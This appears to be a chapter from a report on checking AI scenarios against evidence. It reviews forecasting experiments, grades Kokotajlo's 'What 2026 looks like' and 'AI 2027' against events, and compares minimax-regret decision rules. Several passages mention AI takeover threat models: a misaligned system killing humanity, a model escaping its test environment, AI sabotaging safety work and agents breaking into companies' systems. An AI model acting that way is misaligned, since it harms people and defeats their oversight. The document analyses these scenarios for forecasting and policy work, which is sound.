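Tetlock later helped run an experiment in which scenario training improved forecasting accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to no training, about 45 minutes of scenario training, or about 45 minutes of probability training. They also randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25.

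Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Mellers and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which measures the distance between a forecast and what happened. The score is calculated by taking the forecast probability of each possible outcome, subtracting 1 if the outcome occurred or 0 if it didn't, squaring the result, and adding up the squares. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02, if it happens, and 1.62 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.5.

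The average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month were as follows.

| Group and training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Individuals, scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Individuals, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Teams, none | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Teams, scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Teams, probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

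Scenario training improved the first-week score of people working alone from 0.44 to 0.41, or about 7%, and probability training improved it to 0.40, or 9%. These gains are small. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.44 corresponds to giving a probability of 53% to the outcome that occurs, and both 0.41 and 0.40 correspond to about 55%.

The gain from scenario training also disappeared in the middle two weeks, and in the last week the teams with scenario training did slightly worse than the teams with none. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, and the trained ones answered fewer, so some of the differences in the table could reflect easier questions. Mellers and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparison by comparing each score with others on the same question. Over the whole year, scenario training still beat no training (p < 0.001), and probability training beat scenario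 training (p = 0.026). In the second year, they kept only the most effective methods and dropped scenario training.

Teamwork often made a bigger difference than either kind of training. By the last week, untrained teams scored 0.22 and untrained individuals 0.31. A scenario workshop is also a group discussion, so when people leave one with better judgement, the conversation may have helped them more than the scenarios did. The tournament's teams had extra help, though, because Mellers and colleagues taught them to criticise one another's forecasts constructively.

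### Why scenarios hurt in one case and helped in the other

The tournament's scenario training taught people to think of new futures and consider more possibilities, much as Tetlock's exercises had. But it also warned them against predicting too much change, and against giving mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made both errors. *Better forecasting*, a chapter on the tournament's methods, describes the training as a way to think a problem through, which included exploring assumptions, identifying drivers and considering the best and worst cases.

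The form of the questions also helped. Most had two possible outcomes, so a forecaster who gave one of them 30% automatically gave the other 70%, and the total could not reach 158%, with or without a warning. Forecasters could still have overestimated the probability of a change they had vividly imagined, but they saw their scores, so they had a chance to notice if they kept doing this.

Both results can therefore be right. Imagining many futures makes each seem more likely, and people need some way to bring their estimates back down. It is less certain that the warning made the difference, because nobody in the tournament received the same training without it, and the volunteers also differed from Tetlock's experts in their questions, feedback and knowledge of the subject. Still, the precaution takes almost no effort. A team presenting four AI scenarios can ask readers to divide 100 points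 among the four and a fifth category for everything else.

### Confidence and wider ranges

A forecaster can express doubt by giving a range instead of a single number, such as a profit margin between 4% and 9%. People's ranges are usually too narrow. *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios widen them. MBA students chose strategic issues they knew about and gave ranges for quantities such as market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker attributes this to the detail in scenarios, which makes unfamiliar futures seem more believable than they should and so counteracts people's excessive faith in the future they already expect.

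That would make the inflated probabilities in Tetlock's exercises part of how scenarios work. A planner who gives a market collapse no chance may benefit from briefly overestimating its likelihood. However, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) points out that the experiment with students had no control group. Some students might have widened their ranges just because somebody asked them to think again.

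Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave 186 psychology undergraduates no scenario, one scenario or two, and asked them to forecast things such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The students apparently mistook having more to think about for knowing more, even though reading that the murder rate could either soar or collapse is a good reason to be less sure.

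The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their main results concern different measures. Schoemaker measured the width of the students' ranges, whereas Kuhn and Sniezek's main result is about how confident people said they were. Kuhn and Sniezek also looked at ranges, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected this kind of uncertainty. People may therefore report more confidence without narrowing their ranges to match. Asking officials how sure they feel could give the wrong answer about whether a set of AI scenarios has made them more open-minded, so it would be better to ask them for ranges.

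A good set of scenarios can also reduce the influence of wording. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example when a safety test is said to catch 90% of dangerous models rather than miss 10%. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did. The second finding is less convincing because, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions.

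The wording of a scenario exercise can also affect people's judgements. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes a controlled experiment that asked people to put values on extreme outcomes that were "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" outcomes did not differ significantly, but asking for "surprising" outcomes changed the answers. Scenario writers who distinguish plausibility from probability can't assume that their workshop participants will do the same.

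### Experts, real decisions and a 30-year horizon

Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops in which transport executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments in American ports, roads and railways over the next 30 years. The scenarios came from a 2x2 matrix. Each expert gave recommendations before and after spending the morning on one scenario, and again after seeing how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

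The exercise changed many judgements without significantly changing average confidence. Experts in a workshop at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 judgements, or 69%, while their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. Those in a workshop at a state transport department changed 55% of their judgements, again with no significant overall change in confidence.

Reading a single scenario tended to move experts' judgements in that scenario's direction. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it had done well in their scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it had done badly. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence about the next 30 years. A minister who reads only a scenario about an AI takeover, or only one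 about AI as a cheap and useful tool, may shift in the same way. The experts most certain of their views changed only about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, roughly half the rate of everyone else.

People can make more extreme forecasts from a scenario when they have also seen its opposite. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the one they were judging, although the two scenarios describe separate worlds and the second should have made no difference. In a set that contains both a paradise and an extinction, each may therefore look more extreme than it would alone. An experiment in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* found that adding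 such scenarios to past sales figures could worsen demand forecasts and production decisions.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues asked experts how the government should invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money and decide later. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

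This is encouraging for anyone who wants scenarios to discourage premature commitments, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, and someone who likes flexibility will probably choose it for both ports and railways, so the statistical tests overstate the result's certainty. The study had no control group, and the questionnaire told the experts which options were more flexible. The experts may also have been wrong to prefer flexibility, since a port that delays building a terminal can lose its customers.

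The organisers of a workshop can influence its results before anyone writes a scenario. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Seeing real but one-sided views of the business world greatly changed how participants saw the future and which scenarios they developed. If an AI workshop opens with a talk about a model that escaped its test environment, the resulting scenarios may partly reflect the choice of speaker.

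### From months to decades

Mellers and colleagues' questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for longer than 418. Most concerned ordinary politics, where forecasters can often look up how frequently similar events have happened. The volunteers could also learn from their results within months. A forecast about whether people will still control AI in 2100 has none of these advantages, so a 7% better score on questions about prime ministers and border clashes is little evidence of how accurate such a forecast would be.

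Forecasters also do worse the further ahead they predict. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock put the benefit of the tournament's training at about 10% and said that hardly anyone does better than chance five years ahead. Slow-moving subjects may be an exception. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. The researchers had chosen subjects that rarely change to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AI changes much faster than those subjects.

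The experiments with longer horizons measured participants' confidence and choices, but not their accuracy. Students in Kuhn and Sniezek's study looked fifty years ahead, and experts in the study by Phadnis and colleagues looked thirty years ahead.

Tetlock's finding about totals is easier to apply to the distant future, because researchers can check it without waiting for an outcome. They could randomly assign people to read either one broad description of an AI takeover or several detailed ones, then ask them for the probability of every outcome in 2100. They could also warn half of each group about totals above 100%. Within a day, they would learn whether the detailed descriptions had inflated the probabilities and whether the warning helped, but not whose probabilities were accurate.

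## Checking scenarios against events

Many AI scenarios can be partly checked before they end, even if they end in 2100, because they start in the present and describe events along the way. Some of those events should already have happened by December 2026.

### What events can test

Dated claims are the easiest part of a scenario to check. If a scenario has AI agents keeping the accounts of most small companies by the end of 2025, readers can check in January 2026 whether that happened. A threshold, such as a billion weekly users, marks when a variable changes value, and it often has no date. Without a date, events can show the variable's current value but not whether the scenario writers were wrong.

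Causal links are harder to test, because an outcome can happen for a different reason. Suppose governments in a scenario ban downloadable AI models after a wave of cyberattacks, and real governments later ban them to protect domestic companies. The scenario's outcome was right, but an official who had relied on its explanation would have been watching for cyberattacks instead of protectionism.

Events can also show whether a set of scenarios included what happened. A partition, which divides all possible outcomes into classes, always passes this test. For example, AI capability will either level off before 2040 or it won't, so no event could refute a set with those two classes. Such a set may still help people organise their thoughts, but passing the test is no evidence that its makers understand AI. A set becomes testable when its makers rule something out or attach a date, a number or a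 cause to one of the classes.

Signposts let people check a set of scenarios before its end date. To be useful, a signpost must be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose someone considers a fast and a slow future equally likely. If a billion people would use AI every week in 90% of fast futures and 80% of slow ones, reaching a billion raises the probability of a fast future only from 50% to 53%. An event that would happen in 60% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones would raise it from 50% to 86%.

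### A story that ended in 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, his attempt at the most realistic story he could write about the next five years. He wrote it year by year, starting with 2022 and assuming that each year had happened as described before writing the next. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged future critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

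| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The largest models earn back their training costs within about a year | Largely correct |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Correct, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: factories were late and the shortage continued |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Wrong: some companies did |
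| 2025 | Developers care more about letting models work for longer than about making them bigger | Correct |
| 2025 | AI matches expert players at the negotiation game Diplomacy | A program called Cicero came close in 2022 |
| 2025 | Researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, and the results are confusing | Correct |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious work | Correct |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Correct, but too low |
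| 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into four political territories | Wrong |

Kokotajlo graded the story himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His most impressive correct predictions were about how the technology developed. In 2021 he described models that write notes to themselves, and "bureaucracies" in which several models call on and review one another. Developers now call these chain of thought and agent frameworks. He made these predictions by asking what the obvious next use of existing technology would be, and says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

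He was less accurate about how agents would be developed. In the story, developers train language models to play games, but real developers trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. This was partly because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay extra for an assistant that plays Minecraft.

The largest miss is propaganda, where Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong but remains unsure how wrong, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also rejects the suggestion that he overestimates how fast the physical world changes, pointing out that he predicted no self-driving cars. But Waymo's taxis were in regular service by 2025, so that prediction also looks wrong. The story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024, but Donald Trump won.

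In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded 35 of the scenario's claims about its first three years. The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong (the printed totals are slightly off). The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's claims build on guesses about the year before.

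For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the following year, got 33 of 69 fully right, or 48%. Kokotajlo's 54% over a longer period looks good beside that, but different people did the grading, and a story contains easy claims that nobody would include in a list of ten predictions. People also remember this story because it did well. Anyone who wrote an equally detailed but badly wrong one in 2021 has had little reason to publicise it.

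### AI 2027 and its moving dates

Kokotajlo used much the same method for *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows some months behind. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence. Late that year, the company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned, and it has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can check, which leaves a small group of people in charge of a superintelligence.

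This scenario is one detailed timeline with a single branch point near the end. It has no ending in which progress stalls or China develops advanced AI first. Its narrow focus makes it a poor survey of possible futures but unusually easy to check against events.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated how fast each of the scenario's numerical predictions was coming true compared with the scenario's timeline. Averaged across categories, events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting all 15 predictions separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the paper used the lower figure.

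In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, whereas the authors put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated SWE-bench scores and underestimated revenue, so these errors may come more from what informed people believed in 2025 than from the use of a story.

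Most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule, though some were easy to get right. For example, the passage about companies training models to follow a written specification described something they were already doing.

A pace of 65% assumes that events are unfolding as they do in the story, only more slowly. This makes sense for revenue, but it can make a wrong prediction look late instead. In the story, by mid-2026 China has brought its AI companies together in a national effort to catch up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that this apparently hadn't happened. If it never happens, adjusting the pace won't make the prediction right.

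The August update put the overall pace at 70–90%. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the authors had since dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. An outside count from April, *AI 2027 Tracker*, listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. It listed 13 as "emerging", a category that gives the grader a lot of freedom, and 9 as not yet testable.

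Collier raised with Kokotajlo the common criticism that parts of *AI 2027* read like science fiction and give readers no reason to believe them. Kokotajlo agreed that every added layer of speculation makes a story less likely. He presented stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts, because writing out the steps can reveal that a future you had dismissed makes sense, or that a future you expected has gaps. This is a good defence of writing the story, but readers can't use it to judge how much of the story to believe.

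Other critics have questioned the dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast behind the story, estimated that AI would take about three times as long to become a superhuman programmer as the other forecasters expected. The forecast relied heavily on time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The authors later conceded that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to fully automated programming, and that people disagree strongly about how the trend will curve. A graph they published also contained an error. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace the model actually implied. In response, the authors added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

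Even in April 2025, the title of AI 2027 didn't match all of its authors' forecasts. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman programmer was 2030. The authors later pushed their dates back, then brought them forward again.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of programming in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
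| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone to reach than automated programming. It is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The shift in November is therefore even larger than it looks from the dates.

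Its main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. On this point, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, came closer than the more careful model that followed it.

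The same team judged that events were behind the scenario in August and ahead of it in November. New evidence explains part of the reversal, but the measures also differ. The August figure averaged many indicators, while the November one covers only how much AI accelerates AI research and is based on a single company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The acceleration is probably real, but such an uncertain estimate is a weak basis for choosing between 2027 and 2029.

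### The centre's thresholds

The Centre for Future Generations finished its scenarios in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared. The Centre defined its nine yes-or-no parameters precisely enough for others to check, as well as the factors it considered but left out, such as job losses and the number of AI users.

| Threshold | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A billion people use AI every week | Met |
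| The US leads China by less than a year | Met |
| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others | Not met |
| AI can speed up the whole AI research process at least threefold | Probably not met |
| A known method keeps AI aligned when people can't judge its work | Not met |
| The US and China have both launched huge projects to win the AI race | Apparently not met |
| At least 20 countries, including both, restrict advanced AI by binding agreement | Not met |
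| AI adds five percentage points to US unemployment | Not met |
| Agents reliably do routine office tasks | Unclear |
| Guardrails are good enough to prevent very large-scale misuse | Unclear |
| Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations | Unclear |

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which is enough on its own to settle the first question. The figure is weak evidence about which scenario we are in, because AI could easily become that popular even if progress were slow. The AI Futures Project's August update cites a capabilities index that puts the gap between the US and China at about four months. The project suspects that the real gap is larger, but it would have to be three times that estimate to change the answer.

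The threefold speed-up is the most important threshold because automated research drives the centre's fastest scenarios. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a twofold speed-up from all causes, with AI responsible for only part of it. METR would not be surprised by a figure as high as three, so the evidence only just allows that the threshold has been met.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) helps explain why the whole research process speeds up less than its parts. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would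 go only twice as fast. To make it three times as fast, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work instantly.

The centre's definition also counts abilities that nobody has put to use, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company meets it. Insiders may also find it hard. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

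Three thresholds are unclear for different reasons. The definition of useful agents requires reliability and roughly human performance on every relevant benchmark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, but that success rate is too low to count as reliable. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that guardrails would prevent one, and one of the centre's tests for misuse, a change of more than 3% in an election result, would be extremely difficult to trace to AI. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't tell which downloadable models have passed 10²⁷ operations.

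The comparison also shows a gap in the scenario set. As of December 2026, there has been no threefold speed-up and alignment remains unsolved. The centre's first published exclusion ruled out this exact combination. The team had expected misalignment to matter less in such a world, but AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems by then. The final stories are looser than the exclusions and allow for this combination, but anyone who applied the published rule strictly would have no scenario for the present.

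### What became of the plateau

Plateau, the slowest scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, contains many predictions with dates. In it, coding agents are routine in software teams by the middle of 2026, and specialised agents catch on sooner than general ones. Both predictions have held up well, but they would also be true in the faster scenarios, so they aren't evidence for Plateau over the others.

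The claims that distinguish this scenario have failed. In it, developers run out of high-quality data, investors lose interest, and progress levels off by late 2026. Kinniment and colleagues instead found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that models can manage would grow from one hour to ten hours in a year. Money has also kept coming in. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years.

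Events have therefore refuted this plateau scenario, with its specific dates and causes, but they can't rule out plateaus in general. AI capabilities could still level off in 2028 at a much higher point, perhaps because electricity runs short or because some kinds of research judgement are hard to train. Anyone who keeps a plateau in the set of scenarios should now write a new one with a different cause and a higher ceiling, and state what would count against it.

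A plateau may also become harder to recognise. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure as models improve. When a model can already do almost everything on a test, its score stops rising even if the model keeps improving. A signpost based on that test would then falsely indicate a plateau.

### When people react to the story

Scenarios about society can change what they describe, which is called reflexivity. A warning looks wrong when people heed it and the predicted harm doesn't happen. The AI Futures Project wants *AI 2027* to have this effect. It lists posts that include proposals for slowing American AI development, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If governments followed this advice and no superintelligence appeared by 2030, critics could call *AI 2027* a false alarm even if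 the project claimed to have prevented a disaster.

The response since August has been to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Stating the 60% on its own separates the forecast about technology from the forecast about politics. The drawback is that nobody can score the 60% forecast if a slowdown happens, and people will argue over whether a six-week delay or a new licensing law counts as one.

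The causal links can help settle such a dispute. If researchers caught AI systems sabotaging safety work shortly before governments intervened, as in *AI 2027*, the warning would have been partly right. If governments acted only because the story had frightened voters, the absence of a catastrophe would not show whether the warning was right. Writers who want credit for a heeded warning should therefore name signs that would appear before anyone needs to act.

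A scenario that describes a race can also help cause one. Suppose two governments each value mutual restraint at 4 points, racing while the other holds back at 3, racing each other at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, the expected value of restraint is 4*q* and that of racing is *q* + 2, so restraint is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A widely read scenario that lowers each government's confidence that the other will hold back from 75% to 60% would start a race that neither wanted, and its writers would appear to have foreseen it.

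So far there is little sign that these scenarios have pushed China to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made competition with China central to its argument, as *AI 2027* did a year later. In *How did Leopold do*, a discussion of that essay's record, one commenter argues that China spends little on AI compared with the United States and has even discouraged its companies from importing Nvidia's chips. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the AI Futures Project's finding that China has not yet "woken up". The scenarios could still encourage a race, because officials in both countries are still reading them. *AI 2027* branches toward its better ending only after both countries have raced for two years, so a reader could finish it without seeing a future in which the race never starts.

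### From the next few years to the next century

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should persuade people to believe *AI 2027*, and he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *What 2026 looks like* covered the steps from text predictors to chatbots to agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more steps, including new kinds of AI design and an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

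The record is much weaker evidence about endings decades away, because very different endings can share the same beginning. In a note he added to the 2021 story, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in 2027 in his unfinished draft of the next chapter. Yet he believed that many readers who expected transformative AI to take more than twenty years had found the published part about right. The story's success up to 2026 doesn't show whether he or those readers were right about what follows. The two endings of *AI 2027* also share the same history until late 2027, so every correct prediction before then is equally good evidence for human extinction and for human control.

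Kokotajlo was very good at predicting what developers would build next, but much worse at predicting elections, propaganda and how people would divide up the internet. Someone can foresee agents, automated research and even the year superintelligence arrives without knowing whether voters will tolerate these technologies, what governments will do with them, or what goals the systems will pursue. Those factors would decide how humans and AI live together in 2100.

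## Choosing policies across scenarios

A government has to choose a policy even if it can't agree on how likely its AI scenarios are. Planners have several ways of choosing without probabilities, and their choice can depend heavily on which scenarios they include.

The simplest method is stress-testing, in which officials work out how a policy would perform in each scenario. GO-Science designed its AI scenarios for this and suggests that teams start by asking, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" For example, a ministry might plan a programme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, few people would need it. In Augmented Growth, where AI creates many new roles, it would work well. In Transformation Economy, AI replaces people in most tasks and most of the profits go abroad, so the programme might train people for jobs that no longer exist.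 The ministry could respond by adding income support that grows with unemployment.

A stress test shows in which scenarios a policy fails. Most policies fail in at least one, so planners choosing between policies also need a rule for comparing their failures.

### Worst cases and regrets

Suppose a government can accelerate AI development, halt it, or hedge by continuing more slowly and spending heavily on safety. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

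| Policy | 1. Fast, safe progress | 2. Steady, safe progress | 3. Progress stalls | 4. AI turns hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 8 | 2 | −20 |
| Hedge | 7 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Halt | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One rule is to choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are −20, −5 and 0, so the government halts. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers methods used in climate economics, describes this kind of rule as often too conservative. The government would still halt even if hedging scored 1,000 in scenario 1. Zachary (2016) points out in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* that the rule can also give too much influence to a scenario that is terrible whatever anyone does. If an asteroid scenario scored −100 for two policies and −99 for the third, the government would choose the third because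 of that one point.

Minimax regret avoids the asteroid problem by measuring only what a better choice would have gained. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the best score that any available policy achieves there, minus the policy's own score. In scenario 4, the best score is 0 and accelerating scores −20, so accelerating has a regret of 20. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

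| Policy | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | Regret in 3 | Regret in 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Halt | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Hedging ranks first, although it is the best policy only in scenario 3. Climate researchers use the same rule on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures.

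### Leaving out the hostile AI

Without scenario 4, the largest regrets become 2 for accelerating, 3 for hedging and 8 for halting, so accelerating becomes the best choice by this rule. The policies, the remaining scores and the rule itself haven't changed. An official who wants to accelerate therefore only has to persuade colleagues that a hostile AI is too implausible to include, and doesn't have to defend the −20.

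The choice of scenarios partly determines which policy is chosen. GO-Science built its 2023 set from 32 combinations of extreme values, cut them to 13 by removing incoherent ones, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a workshop. But in the 2026 set, which follows the same method, only Take-Off has a summary that describes severe risks from misaligned systems. Without that scenario, policies that speed up AI would pass the stress test much more easily.

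Zachary proves that when the decision is how much of something to buy or build, and the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), two scenarios always determine the minimax-regret answer. The others make no difference unless they become more extreme. In 2015, National Grid, which operated Britain's electricity system, used 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity the country needed for the winter of 2019–20. Two fairly minor variants, one with low demand and one with cold weather, determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts.

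In that case the rule did no harm. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability would have led to 48.0 gigawatts, because the scenarios were spaced fairly evenly and their regret curves had nearly the same shape. AI scenarios are rarely this regular, because they can differ in kind, such as in whether the AI is hostile, rather than only in the level of demand.

Studies of other planning problems disagree about how much the choice of scenarios matters. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) compared sets of scenarios for an imaginary town that pollutes a lake. Different sets gave the policies very different robustness scores but ranked them in much the same order. The paper also describes an airport study in which a fixed plan did best across a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan did best across a wide one. *Evaluating the sensitivity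 of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found important differences between designs for a reservoir in Tanzania that were optimised for different groups of scenarios. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that even an analysis described as neutral relies on assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors are independent.

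A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with each scenario left out in turn. In the example, hedging still wins if scenario 1, 2 or 3 is left out. Only leaving out scenario 4 changes the answer, so the government should focus its debate on that scenario.

### Splitting scenarios and adding policies

Minimax regret does resist one kind of manipulation, splitting a scenario into near-copies. Suppose the team splits scenario 4 into two scenarios with the same scores, one in which the hostile AI gains power by hacking and one in which it does so by persuasion. The policies' largest regrets remain 20, 5 and 8, because a repeated column adds no new regret values.

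Equal weighting doesn't have this protection, since probabilities assigned in this way depend on how people divide up the future.

| Versions of scenario 4 | Average for accelerate | Average for hedge | Average for halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Two | −4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Three | −6.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

With three hostile-AI stories, halting wins.

But an adviser could change which policy minimax regret recommends by adding one that nobody would adopt. For example, a reckless "sprint" that scores 30, 0, 0 and −60 has a largest regret of 60, so it would not be chosen. However, it raises the best score in scenario 1 from 10 to 30, which raises the largest regret to 23 for hedging and 28 for halting. Accelerating's largest regret stays at 20, so accelerating now wins.

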